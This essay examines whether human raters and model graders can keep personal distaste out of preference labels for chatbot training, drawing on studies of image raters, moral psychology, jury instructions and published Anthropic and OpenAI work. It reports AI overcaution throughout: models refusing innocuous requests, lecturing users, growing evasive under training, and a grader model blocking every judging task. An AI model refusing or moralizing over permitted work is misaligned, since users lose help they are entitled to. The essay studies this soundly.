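Asking each person for more ratings helps little. At a correlation of 0.2, one rater can never supply more information than five independent ratings would, however many answers she labels. At least 58 raters per group would be necessary even if each of them labeled thousands of answers. Each group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment produced 4,000 labels, but under the same assumption those labels carry about as much information about the overall split as 98 independent ones. An experiment of that size would detect a fall from 30% to 20% only about 37% of the time. Chance could easily produce the difference of 3 or 4 points in their overall split.

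A trial on preference labels could keep the same four groups and show raters pairs of drafts, one faithful to an offensive request and one sanitized. The main result would be the share of raters who choose the faithful draft. In the crime story example, the clause raised that share from 48% to 64%, and detecting a change that large would take about 700 choices from 36 raters per group. In some pairs, the milder draft should be the better one because the other includes usable instructions for hurting someone. Raters who set aside distaste properly would choose the faithful crime story and still reject the draft with those instructions.

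## Can raters tell distaste from harm?

A rater can follow an instruction to set aside personal offense only if she notices her distaste and can judge the answer without it. Research on image raters, moral judgment and jurors suggests that people often only partly manage this. None of those studies tested such an instruction in a rater guideline. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues included one, but it measured agreement among raters, not the influence of disgust.

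### What image raters wrote

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators explain their safety ratings in *Just a strange pic*. They recruited 637 people through Prolific and showed each of them about 50 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. The 1,000 image-prompt pairs came from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts designed to get image generators to produce unsafe images. Annotators scored each image from 0 to 4, ticked reasons such as violence or stereotyping, and could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, on about 17% of the ratings.

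The researchers had the language model GPT-4o label each comment with the moral concerns it expressed. One of these concerns, purity, is about avoiding physical or spiritual contamination, and psychologists link it closely to disgust. Comments that expressed purity concerns tended to get higher harm ratings, with a regression coefficient of 0.85. The coefficients for care (concern about suffering) and equality were 0.79 and 0.76. If these figures are in scale points, they are large, because the average rating in every demographic group was between 0.70 and 1.24.

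Annotators also agreed less on purity and care comments. This link was much weaker, with a coefficient of 0.04, which the researchers describe as a decrease although the printed value is positive.

The study can't show that disgust makes people see harm, because its main question was how "harmful or offensive" the annotator found the image. Someone who found a picture revolting but harmless was right to give it a high score. The instructions also told annotators to "actively refer to your unique values and your personal experiences", which is close to the opposite of telling them to set aside personal offense. Every annotator received the same instructions, so nobody knows whether telling them to set offense aside would have weakened the link between purity and harm.

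The result is also a correlation among people who chose to comment. A third of the annotators wrote no comments, while 90 of them (14%) wrote more than 20 each and so supplied at least 35% of all comments. Annotators also scored each image before commenting, so some of the purity language may be a justification for a score they had already given.

GPT-4o was not good at recognizing purity, either. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts and comments that trained annotators had already labeled. It found 20% of the 456 that expressed purity, and 31% of all its purity flags were correct, so it made about 90 correct flags and 200 false ones. The true link between purity and harm ratings is probably stronger than the measured one if GPT-4o's mistakes on the image comments were random, but it could be weaker if GPT-4o tended to flag purity in any comment about a shocking image.

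In their comments, annotators often called distorted faces "disturbing" or took them as a sign of harm, although the task didn't mention image quality. One interpreted a distorted face as "indicative of pain", mistaking a technical fault for an injury. Another wrote of a different picture that it was not harmful at all and that the man just had a bit of a distorted face. Evidently, some people can separate an unpleasant appearance from harm, at least some of the time.

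Many annotators also judged the prompt, although the researchers had told them to concentrate on the image. The comment box asked for remarks about both, so this is weaker evidence of confusion than it may seem. Several comments show annotators keeping the two apart. One wrote that "even though the prompt is bad the photo generated is fine". This annotator found the prompt objectionable but left that out of the verdict on the image, which is the skill a set-aside clause requires.

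Distaste can also distract raters from harm. In the comments, nudity seemed to outweigh other problems in the same image, such as stereotypes or violence. The researchers suggest this is because nudity is easier to identify, while stereotyping is a matter of degree. A chatbot rater preoccupied with the explicit language in a story might similarly overlook a paragraph of usable instructions for hurting someone.

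Annotators used the word "disgust" only 13 times, compared with 233 mentions of fear, though some wrote "eww" or "yuk" instead. If a company asks raters for written reasons, as the HelpSteer3-Preference project did, few are likely to write that they were disgusted.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Annotators also scored how harmful or offensive other people would find each image. Every group gave higher scores for others than for themselves. The differences in the table may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

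| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

The pattern also held for most individuals. About 79% of annotators gave a higher average score for harm to others, and 11% did the reverse. The difference was smaller among women than among men. The researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs to test whether women were reacting to images of women, and the result hardly changed.

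These scores are mildly encouraging for set-aside clauses, since they show that people don't assume everyone shares their reaction. But they suggest that requiring chatbot raters to judge by local standards, as Google's search raters must, could backfire. If the raters imagined the public as more sensitive than themselves, they would mark offensive answers down more often than if they had used their own taste.

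Raters might also be wrong about what the public thinks. For one image whose prompt involved the n-word, every non-Black annotator labeled the result unsafe and every Black annotator labeled it safe. This is a single image, but it shows how badly people can misjudge what others find harmful.

It is unclear whether annotators agreed more on harm to self or harm to others. Wang and colleagues report more agreement on harm to self, but their agreement scores are 0.568 for self and 0.658 for others, where a higher score means more agreement.

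### Do people see victims in what disgusts them?

Some guidelines ask only whether an answer does harm, to keep the rater's feelings out of the judgment. This works if a disgusted person can admit that nobody was hurt, and psychologists disagree about how readily people admit this.

Gray, Schein and Ward argued in 2014 that people perceive victims even in disgusting acts that seem to have none. In their view, people understand wrongdoing as one party acting deliberately and another suffering, so when an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, they perceive one anyway. On this account, people see the victim from the start rather than inventing one afterwards to defend their disgust. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) describes a loop in which perceived harm makes an act seem wrong, and its apparent wrongness makes people perceive more harm.

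The best-known evidence against this view comes from an older paper, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993). The researchers interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. In each city, half of the participants were of high socioeconomic status and half of low. The researchers wrote stories about private acts that would offend people without hurting anyone. In one, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

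After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether anyone was hurt, and whether seeing it would bother the participant. To test for moral condemnation, the interviewer also asked whether the person in the story should be stopped or punished, and whether the act would still be bad in a country where it was the custom.

To find condemnation that didn't depend on harm, the researchers looked separately at cases where a participant said that nobody was hurt but that the act would bother them. The table shows the adults' answers in those cases.

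| Adults | Stop or punish the person | Wrong even where it is the custom |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 65% | 76% |
| Recife, high status | 47% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 60% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 41% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 78% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 16% | 10% |
| All groups | 51% | 47% |

About half of the time, adults condemned acts they had just called harmless. The exceptions were mostly university students, especially those in Philadelphia. In the groups that tended to condemn the acts, 70% of participants' answers about whether an act bothered them matched their view on whether it was wrong everywhere, compared with only 56% of their answers about harm. In the more permissive groups, the answers about harm matched more often, at 66%, compared with 55% for the answers about being bothered.

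If the people who write a company's rating guidelines resemble the Philadelphia students, they may naturally equate "harmless" with "acceptable", though many of their raters may not. But the study had only 30 adults in each group and is more than thirty years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to present-day raters.

The interviews also partly support Gray's side. Adults mentioned a possible victim in 38% of cases, even though the researchers had tried to write stories without one. They usually meant the person in the story, saying, for example, that the man with the chicken might get sick. They named somebody else in only 13% of all cases. For a story about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret, however, most adults saw some potential harm, such as guilt or the distress of parents who found out. And a participant who denied that anyone was "hurt" may still have felt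 that the act damaged something, such as the country whose flag the woman cut up.

The dispute depends partly on how broadly one defines harm. *Volkswagen Moral Psychology*, an essay published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, accuses Gray and his colleagues of a bait and switch, saying they sometimes defend a weak version of their theory in which harm can be institutional or even spiritual. Under a definition that broad, most things that disgust people will count as harmful to somebody. A company can write a harm criterion without settling the theory, but it should say which kinds of harm count, since raters may otherwise use the broad meaning.

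### What a disgusted rater would do

If Haidt and colleagues are right, a rater who is revolted by the bloody draft of the debt collector's story can still say truthfully that it hurts nobody. Her disgust becomes a problem when she chooses the better draft, because she may condemn the bloody one while granting that it is harmless. A separate question about harm would then give the company a harm label mostly unaffected by disgust, and the set-aside clause would be most useful when raters give their overall preference.

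If Gray and his colleagues are right, distaste also affects the harm label. The rater might believe that the draft could traumatize readers or encourage violence. Telling her to ignore her distaste would do little, since she thinks she is reporting a danger. It would help more to make her say who would be hurt and how, and then compare her answer with the written criterion. Another rater can check a claim such as "A reader might copy the method in paragraph three."

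Rating fiction is harder than the task in the interviews. Eating a dead pet hurts nobody, but the debt collector in the story beats people up, so a rater inclined to look for a victim will find one. She has to distinguish the harm the story describes from any harm the text could do.

Wang and colleagues asked about harm and offense in one question, so their results don't favor either side. An annotator who imagined a victim and one who was merely revolted would both have given a high score. Asking about harm and offense separately would distinguish the two. If annotators who were offended by a harmless image usually also called it harmful, that would support Gray's view. If they usually called it offensive but harmless, a narrow question about harm would be a good way to keep distaste out of the ratings.

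A rater who is disgusted by a draft will probably stay disgusted even after she correctly decides that it is harmless. *Presumption of Harm* cites a 1986 experiment in which people were repelled by a sweater worn by someone who had died of cancer, although they knew that cancer isn't contagious. A guideline can therefore correct a rater's beliefs about danger without removing her disgust, which she still has to set aside.

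People can sometimes identify their own distaste when pressed. Haidt and Hersh found in 2001 that many participants who tried to explain why a harmless taboo violation was wrong cited their own shock, disgust or discomfort. A follow-up question such as "Is there any reason other than your own reaction?" might therefore get more honest answers than an optional comment box. But it would also slow down the work, and raters who know that disgust isn't an accepted reason could make up another one.

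### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Courts rely on a similar instruction. In the *Stanford Law Review*, Sklansky describes an "instruction to disregard", in which a judge tells jurors to ignore evidence they have already seen or heard. Judges use it when they decide that testimony or an exhibit was inadmissible. Psychologists have often tested whether jurors can then decide the case as if they had never encountered the evidence.

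*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. The instructions may still have helped, since one that only halved the effect would be worth giving.

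The reason given for the instruction seems to affect whether people follow it. In a 1997 experiment, Kassin and Sommers found that jurors disregarded inadmissible evidence when it was excluded as unreliable, but not when it was excluded on a legal technicality. Jurors may be reluctant to ignore something they think is true. A rater might be more willing to set aside her disgust if she were told that it is poor evidence of danger. If she were told only that the company didn't want her opinion, she might conclude that the company was ignoring a real problem.

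Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) start from the finding that jurors who hear inadmissible evidence are more likely to convict, even when the admissible evidence is the same. Appeals courts still treat the instruction to disregard such evidence as a sufficient safeguard. In randomized trials, the researchers compared the instruction alone with the instruction plus other measures drawn from psychology. Companies could test their clauses on personal offense the same way, by giving an explanation or practice examples to one group of raters but not another.

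Instructions can also have the wrong effect. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?*, a judge's order to ignore evidence sometimes makes that evidence more influential, perhaps by drawing attention to it. At other times, jurors try so hard to ignore damaging evidence that they lean toward the defendant. A rater could overcorrect in the same way and favor gory drafts to prove that she isn't squeamish.

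An invented example shows why a company should worry about this. Suppose one of two drafts contains usable instructions for hurting someone. 60% of raters feel no distaste, and 80% of them choose the milder, safer draft. The other 40% always choose the milder draft out of distaste. Without a clause, 12% of all raters (0.60 × 20%) choose the dangerous draft. If a clause makes half of the distaste group overcorrect and always choose the bloodier, dangerous draft, its share rises to 32% (12% + 20%). On the harmless crime story, the same overcorrection would make the clause look successful by raising the faithful draft's share from 48% to 68%.

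A set-aside clause is more like a limiting instruction, which allows jurors to use evidence for one purpose but not another. In a murder trial, for instance, jurors might use a gruesome photograph to work out how the victim died, but they shouldn't convict the defendant because the picture horrified them. A rater likewise has to read a story closely to judge it, even if it upsets her. Lieberman and Arndt concluded in a 2000 review that most research had found that jurors didn't follow limiting instructions, and that the instructions could even make jurors pay more attention to the evidence.

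### How a rater's job differs from a juror's

Jurors usually have to ignore information about the case, such as a confession that the police obtained improperly. If the confession is true, ignoring it makes the verdict less accurate, and a conscientious juror may resist for that reason. A rater has to ignore her own reaction, which is often unrelated to whether an answer is dangerous, so she should find the clause easier to accept. It may be no easier to follow, because she has to work out for herself how much of her low opinion of a story is due to disgust, whereas a juror knows which testimony the judge excluded.

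Raters and jurors also work under different conditions. A jury usually decides one case after hours or days of evidence, and its members can remind each other of the judge's instruction. A rater often works quickly and alone, with nobody to object when she gives a bad reason.

Unlike jurors, raters judge many answers, so a company can train them on examples that experts have already labeled, as the PLLuM project did. A company can also tolerate more failure than a court, because it combines labels from many people. If a clause only partly reduces the effect of distaste on those labels, the reward model may still prefer the right draft. A defendant depends on a single jury, and if that jury fails to ignore the confession, it doesn't help that most others would have.

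## What happened when laboratories changed their instructions?

Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their models behaved after the companies changed their rating instructions or found gaps in them. Neither company reports adding an instruction to set aside personal offense. The changes concerned evasive answers, needless refusals and lecturing, which a rater might reward because a request disgusted her. Other things usually changed at the same time, so the instructions can account for only part of any improvement.

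### Anthropic's tie-breaker against evasive answers

The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's early harmlessness data judged replies only by harm, so they favored evasive ones such as "I can't answer that," which hurt nobody. *Constitutional AI* reports that the assistant trained on their choices often refused to answer controversial questions. Once a user had said something objectionable, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

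For the tests in that paper, the researchers told workers that when two answers were about equally harmless, they should choose the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one over the evasive one. This instruction applied only to tests comparing one model with another. Anthropic had collected the human training data earlier, under the old instructions, so the new wording could affect the models' scores but not their training.

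Anthropic converts workers' choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. In the new tests, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless beat a helpful-only model on harmlessness by a much narrower margin than in Anthropic's previous paper. The researchers suspect that the tie-breaker lowered the first model's score because its answers were evasive, and raised the helpful-only model's score.

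An invented example shows how large such an effect could be, even when neither model changes. In the standard Elo formula, a model that wins a share P of comparisons leads by 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)) points. Suppose the helpful-only model gives a dangerous answer in half of the comparisons and loses all of those. In the other half, both answers are harmless but its rival's is evasive. If workers without the tie-breaker pick the evasive answer in 60% of those harmless cases, the rival wins 80% of all comparisons and leads by 241 points. If the tie-breaker cuts that 60% to 20%, the rival wins 60% of all comparisons and leads by 70 points.

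However, comparing the two papers gives only weak evidence about the effect of the instructions, because Anthropic also changed other things. It had mostly recruited workers through Upwork and Mechanical Turk before, but used Surge AI for the new tests. It had also improved the underlying language models and dropped a preliminary training step.

A second measure in *Constitutional AI* is more informative because it covers the same kinds of model within one paper. A language model predicted how harmful each conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, having been trained on workers' ratings of their own success in getting a chatbot to say something harmful. By this measure, the helpful and harmless model kept improving during training. In the comparison tests, its harmlessness score fell in the later stages, and the researchers suspect this was because the model grew more evasive. The two measures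 used different prompts and came from different tasks, but the tie-breaker is a likely reason they disagree. A short instruction can probably change labels considerably when it concerns something workers can easily see in the text.

The tie-breaker may also have rewarded lecturing, since Anthropic wanted answers that "explained the nature of the harm". When a prompt asked whether you can trust Asians, the older model declined in one sentence. The model trained with the paper's new method called the question's implications harmful and suggested therapy if the user struggled with such issues. A worker following the tie-breaker should choose the second reply, although OpenAI's later default against preachy refusals would count against that reply.

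In the new method, a language model replaced the people who had labeled answers for harmlessness. For each pair of answers, the model received one of 16 written principles at random and used it to choose the better answer. Chatbots trained too long on these labels responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

In response, Anthropic's researchers rewrote some of the principles used to produce the training labels. One new version tells the grader to choose the less harmful answer but avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". The researchers say the rewriting seemed to improve the chatbot's behavior, but they give no measurement. They thought it also helped to use many principles and to make the labels less extreme.

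### Underspecified instructions and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had warned of a related problem, in which a model trained to refuse certain requests might over-generalize and refuse innocuous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows an early version of GPT-4 doing this. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, it replied that it couldn't help people obtain illegal or harmful products.

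OpenAI says that undesired behavior can arise when "instructions to labelers were underspecified". The report's main text then mentions advice on committing crimes and excessive caution. The system card, a safety document included with the report, describes the caution separately, without giving a cause. OpenAI's diagnosis comes from the people who ran the training and may well be right, but the company published neither the vague instructions nor a test of clearer ones.

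OpenAI's remedy relied mainly on GPT-4, which used a written rubric to sort a chatbot's answers into categories. The categories included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content and a safe answer. The chatbot earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. In one published rubric, the simplest refusal contains an apology and a statement of inability, with no reasons or mention of policy, which leaves no room for moralizing.

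According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. The first figure doesn't measure excessive caution, and neither measures lecturing separately. OpenAI had also trained a new underlying model, removed some erotic text from its training data, added safety prompts and data from outside experts, and rewritten some preference data that conflicted with the rubrics. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from clearer instructions.

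OpenAI presented the later answer about cigarettes as an example of reduced refusals. The model listed places to buy cheap cigarettes, but it began by declining to endorse smoking and ended with advice to quit. This suggests that reducing refusals doesn't automatically stop a model from lecturing.

Another example is a request for jokes to roast a man who is Muslim and uses a wheelchair. The early model wrote demeaning jokes about his religion and his disability. The launch version declined to write jokes that might offend someone on those grounds and offered friendly ones instead. OpenAI concedes in its caption that "assuming offensiveness can itself be offensive".

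### Scoring a refusal's style

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) say in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that annotators without enough guidance may rely on personal biases, which can make the model overly cautious or judgmental. Their example is a personal bias unrelated to disgust. A group of annotators favored answers to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no use to people elsewhere.

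The OpenAI team broke its policy into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions. One is that the answer uses judgmental language to criticize the user's request or values, as in "That request is reprehensible." A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. When the chatbot should firmly refuse a request, the ideal answer contains only a short apology and a clear statement that it can't comply. Judgmental, insulting or threatening language makes the refusal unacceptable.

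These estimates then adjust the score from the ordinary reward model:

Total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as the probability that it is judgmental, and each w is that feature's weight. In an invented example, the reward model scores a brief refusal 0.9 and a scolding one 1.2. The grader estimates the probability of judgmental language at 2% for the brief refusal and 95% for the scolding one. With a weight of −2, the final scores are 0.86 for the brief refusal and −0.70 for the scolding one.

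The researchers generated sets of better and worse answers and fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better answers outscored the worse ones by at least one point. The brief refusal's lead of 1.56 in the example would meet that target. The largest grader was right about judgmental language 91.2% of the time on answers the researchers had labeled themselves.

Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety labels. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the finished models' answers without seeing which model had written them.

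| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model needs to do well on both. The model with human labels was the safest but refused about 15% of safe requests. In one case, it wouldn't discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

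The human raters knew the policy, had detailed scoring guidelines and had labeled similar prompts for several months. Both methods tried to enforce the same kind of policy, so the gap in F1 can't be attributed to better wording. The rule-based method also used synthetic sample answers and applied the rules directly during training, without first turning them into preference labels. People and the automatic system also sorted some of the prompts differently.

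The model trained on human labels did better on refusal style. In tests on smaller models, 93.8% of its answers to prompts it should refuse had the ideal style, compared with 76.7% for the rule-based model. The grader used much the same propositions in this test as in the rule-based training, which should if anything have favored the rule-based model. People with detailed instructions can therefore teach a chatbot to refuse without scolding.

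The same experiments allow a rough before-and-after comparison. A model trained on OpenAI's outdated safety data scored 0% for refusal style, but so did the model trained without any safety data. The paper doesn't describe the old instructions, and the old data may have taught a different form of refusal, so the rise from 0% to 93.8% doesn't show that vague instructions had made raters judgmental.

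A gap in the instructions led the first model trained on the new human labels to refuse every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers had asked raters to collect varied answers for each prompt but hadn't said how often these should include a refusal. So only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal marked as a bad answer, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data had this effect even though it made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

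The researchers fixed this by adding a bad refusal to each safe prompt by hand. They didn't test a new instruction, but the retrained model no longer refused everything, which is good evidence that the imbalance of examples had caused the problem. This could happen even if no rater was squeamish. A company that saw such a model might still blame its raters' distaste and add a clause telling them to set it aside, which would not correct the balance of examples.

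The rules also give less guidance on lecturing in answers that comply. Under the example policy, which allowed dark fiction, the model was supposed to write a story in which the main character dies by suicide. Judgmental language made a refusal unacceptable, but in a compliant answer it could affect only the score and didn't move the answer to a lower class. The rules would therefore penalize refusing to write the debt collector's story more clearly than lecturing at the end of it.

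### Does the Model Spec show up in behavior?

OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec could in principle show whether chatbots lecture less or write more of the offensive fiction that users request. In February 2025, OpenAI reported improvement on these tests and credited most of it to better alignment. But OpenAI did not report separate results for sensitive content or lecturing in its written account, so the improvement could have come largely from other parts of the specification.

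OpenAI released the test prompts, so outsiders could run the relevant ones on an older and a newer model. That would show whether behavior had changed but not why, because OpenAI revised its models, training and the specification over this period and hasn't said what it told raters before and after.

### When a model does the grading

A grader that feels no disgust may still have learned human preferences in training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Average agreement can be that high even if a model consistently differs from people on a small class of answers. For example, if a model agreed with people on 82% of ordinary comparisons but only 40% of those involving a moral refusal, and moral refusals came up in 5% of comparisons,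 overall agreement would still be about 80%.

Model judges and users have differed in how they rate refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users' judgments with those of two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The models rated refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than users did, but there was no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, so the models weren't just favoring refusals in general. His companion paper, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It found that model judges penalized refusals notably less than users did.

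This doesn't show that model judges share a human reaction to distasteful content. They may have learned to rate ethical refusals highly from developers' rules or from cautious human labels, and either would produce the same scores. Arena users want an answer to their request, so a refusal frustrates them, but a paid rater who finds the request repellent may rate the refusal as highly as the model does. Model judges also work from a prompt, while Arena users vote as they please. A fair test of whether models are more squeamish than raters would give both the same guideline.

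People react strongly to the way a chatbot refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the chatbot's response strategy explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its answers, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. A user who dislikes being refused may therefore mind a sanitized story like draft B less than a refusal.

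Moral refusals remain common in newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave ethical reasons for refusing, which shifted the blame onto the user. The study used GPT-5.5 to label 3,200 pairs of requests and replies, after checking it against 100 examples labeled by people. The study can't show whether model graders encouraged these refusals, but graders that reward ethical refusals more than users do would make them more likely.

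Developers can also make offensiveness one of the grader's criteria. Besides warning against preachiness, *Constitutional AI* includes one principle favoring the answer "least likely to offend a socially-aware audience" and another favoring more family-friendly answers. The grader received a random principle for each pair, so it might choose draft B of the crime story under one of these but have no reason to choose it under a principle about illegal activity. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a rubric for offensive or abusive requests that requires the model judge to penalize compliance. A grader that classed the crime story's swearing as offensive would have to prefer a refusal to draft A.

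Other rubrics do the opposite. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a model judge grades the severity of refusals from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A plain refusal gets a 3, but one that moralizes or scolds gets a 5. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it dwells on risks or ethics without directly addressing the request. These rules would catch a lecture that replaced the crime story, but might miss a draft that quietly removed the violence.

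Sanitization seems to be the hardest of these faults for models to grade. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three model judges to check translations and summaries. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98) and fairly well on whether it had added a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80). The researchers also tried to measure sanitization but dropped it because the judges couldn't score it consistently. A company that relied on model graders could therefore eliminate refusals and warnings from its chatbot's fiction without noticing that the stories had become tame, as Draft B is.

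Even a clear rule needs interpretation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that models judge by a distorted picture of past language instead of how a particular community uses words now. An AI grader might therefore mistake a friendly insult for abuse, as a human rater from outside the community could. Telling the grader to ignore offense wouldn't correct that misunderstanding.

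Some models won't grade at all. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) used human experts and model judges to compare how strictly chatbots moderate content on their websites and through their programming interfaces. According to a summary by Lantern, the researchers tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds, although judging how heavily an answer had been moderated produces nothing harmful. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all the judging tasks. If a grader blocked only the most offensive items and a company discarded them, the chatbot would get no training signal from the answers where distaste and harm are hardest to separate.

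## When should a rater's offense count?

Companies use set-aside clauses to stop raters from marking down harmless answers, such as the bloody crime story. But a rater may also take offense because she has noticed a harm that the guideline's writers missed, as when the contractors objected to Copilot's sexualized edits of women's photos.

Content that targets a group can be harder to catch. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate a post whose writer dislikes Black doctors and calls this a preference. The post contains no slur, threat or swear word, so it would pass a guideline that lists only those things. A rater who followed that guideline and set aside her own reaction would have no reason to flag the post.

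### Who takes offense, and at what

In that study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that insulted no group. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters gave them 3.59.

Raters' beliefs mattered much more than their race. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Squaring that figure suggests these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in ratings. A rough conversion of the difference between racial groups suggests race accounts for about 1%.

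Raters who were more conservative found the anti-Black posts less offensive, but they tended to rate African American English and swearing as more toxic. One of the swearing posts was a complaint about mosquito bites. A company that counted all offense equally could therefore overlook some racism and penalize some harmless swearing.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, studied more ordinary material. For their data set, POPQUORN, 262 people sampled to match the US population by sex, age and race rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher, White raters 0.10 points lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly.

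These figures are less certain than they look because the statistical model allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters, each of whom scored about 50 comments. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error for a group difference would be about 3.3 times as large, and chance could explain the gap between Black and Asian raters. The gap between Black and White raters is larger and probably more reliable.

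Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with earlier annotators' scores for the same comments. White raters' averages correlated at 0.66 with the earlier scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. Another possible reason is that a representative American sample has many more White raters, so their averages contain less random noise.

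Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found similar differences for AI-generated images. They introduced DIVE, the data set of 637 raters whose comments Wang and colleagues analyzed. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. When a Black rater and a White rater were paired at random, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher harm score was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. When a woman was paired with a man, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55.

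The researchers also divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Individual squeamishness wouldn't produce that pattern, because it would make people disagree with their own group as much as with outsiders. Shared experience of a harm could, but so could shared taste. A group difference is therefore a good reason to look at an image again, but it doesn't show who is right.

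### Why a company still needs a written rule

The usual reply is that a developer needs one consistent standard. Röttger and colleagues argue that outsiders can examine and dispute a written standard, unlike a low score given without a reason.

Counting everyone's offense also protects minorities less than it seems to. Black people made up 13% of the raters in the study of 15 posts. If everyone else had scored the anti-Black posts as the White raters did, the overall average would have been 3.62, only 0.03 points above the White average. A written rule against demeaning people because of their race protects minorities no matter how few of them are raters. The rule also applies to raters with racist beliefs, whose scores would otherwise lower the average.

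However, a rule protects people only from the harms its writers thought of. Raters' offense is one way the writers could learn about other harms, but only if it is recorded. A company can have raters label each answer under the current rule and record any offense separately, then use those records to help revise the rule. The revised rule should apply to every rater, including those who never saw the problem.

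### Can raters predict what offends other people?

A company might hope to avoid recruiting a varied pool by asking its existing raters to imagine how others would react. Google does something similar when it tells its search raters to represent the cultural standards of their area.

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested how well people can predict what other political groups will find offensive. They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 Americans rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Raters said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find it.

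The table compares each group's majority prediction with the other group's actual majority view. The figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels, with 0 meaning agreement at chance level.

| Who predicted whose offense | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
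| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

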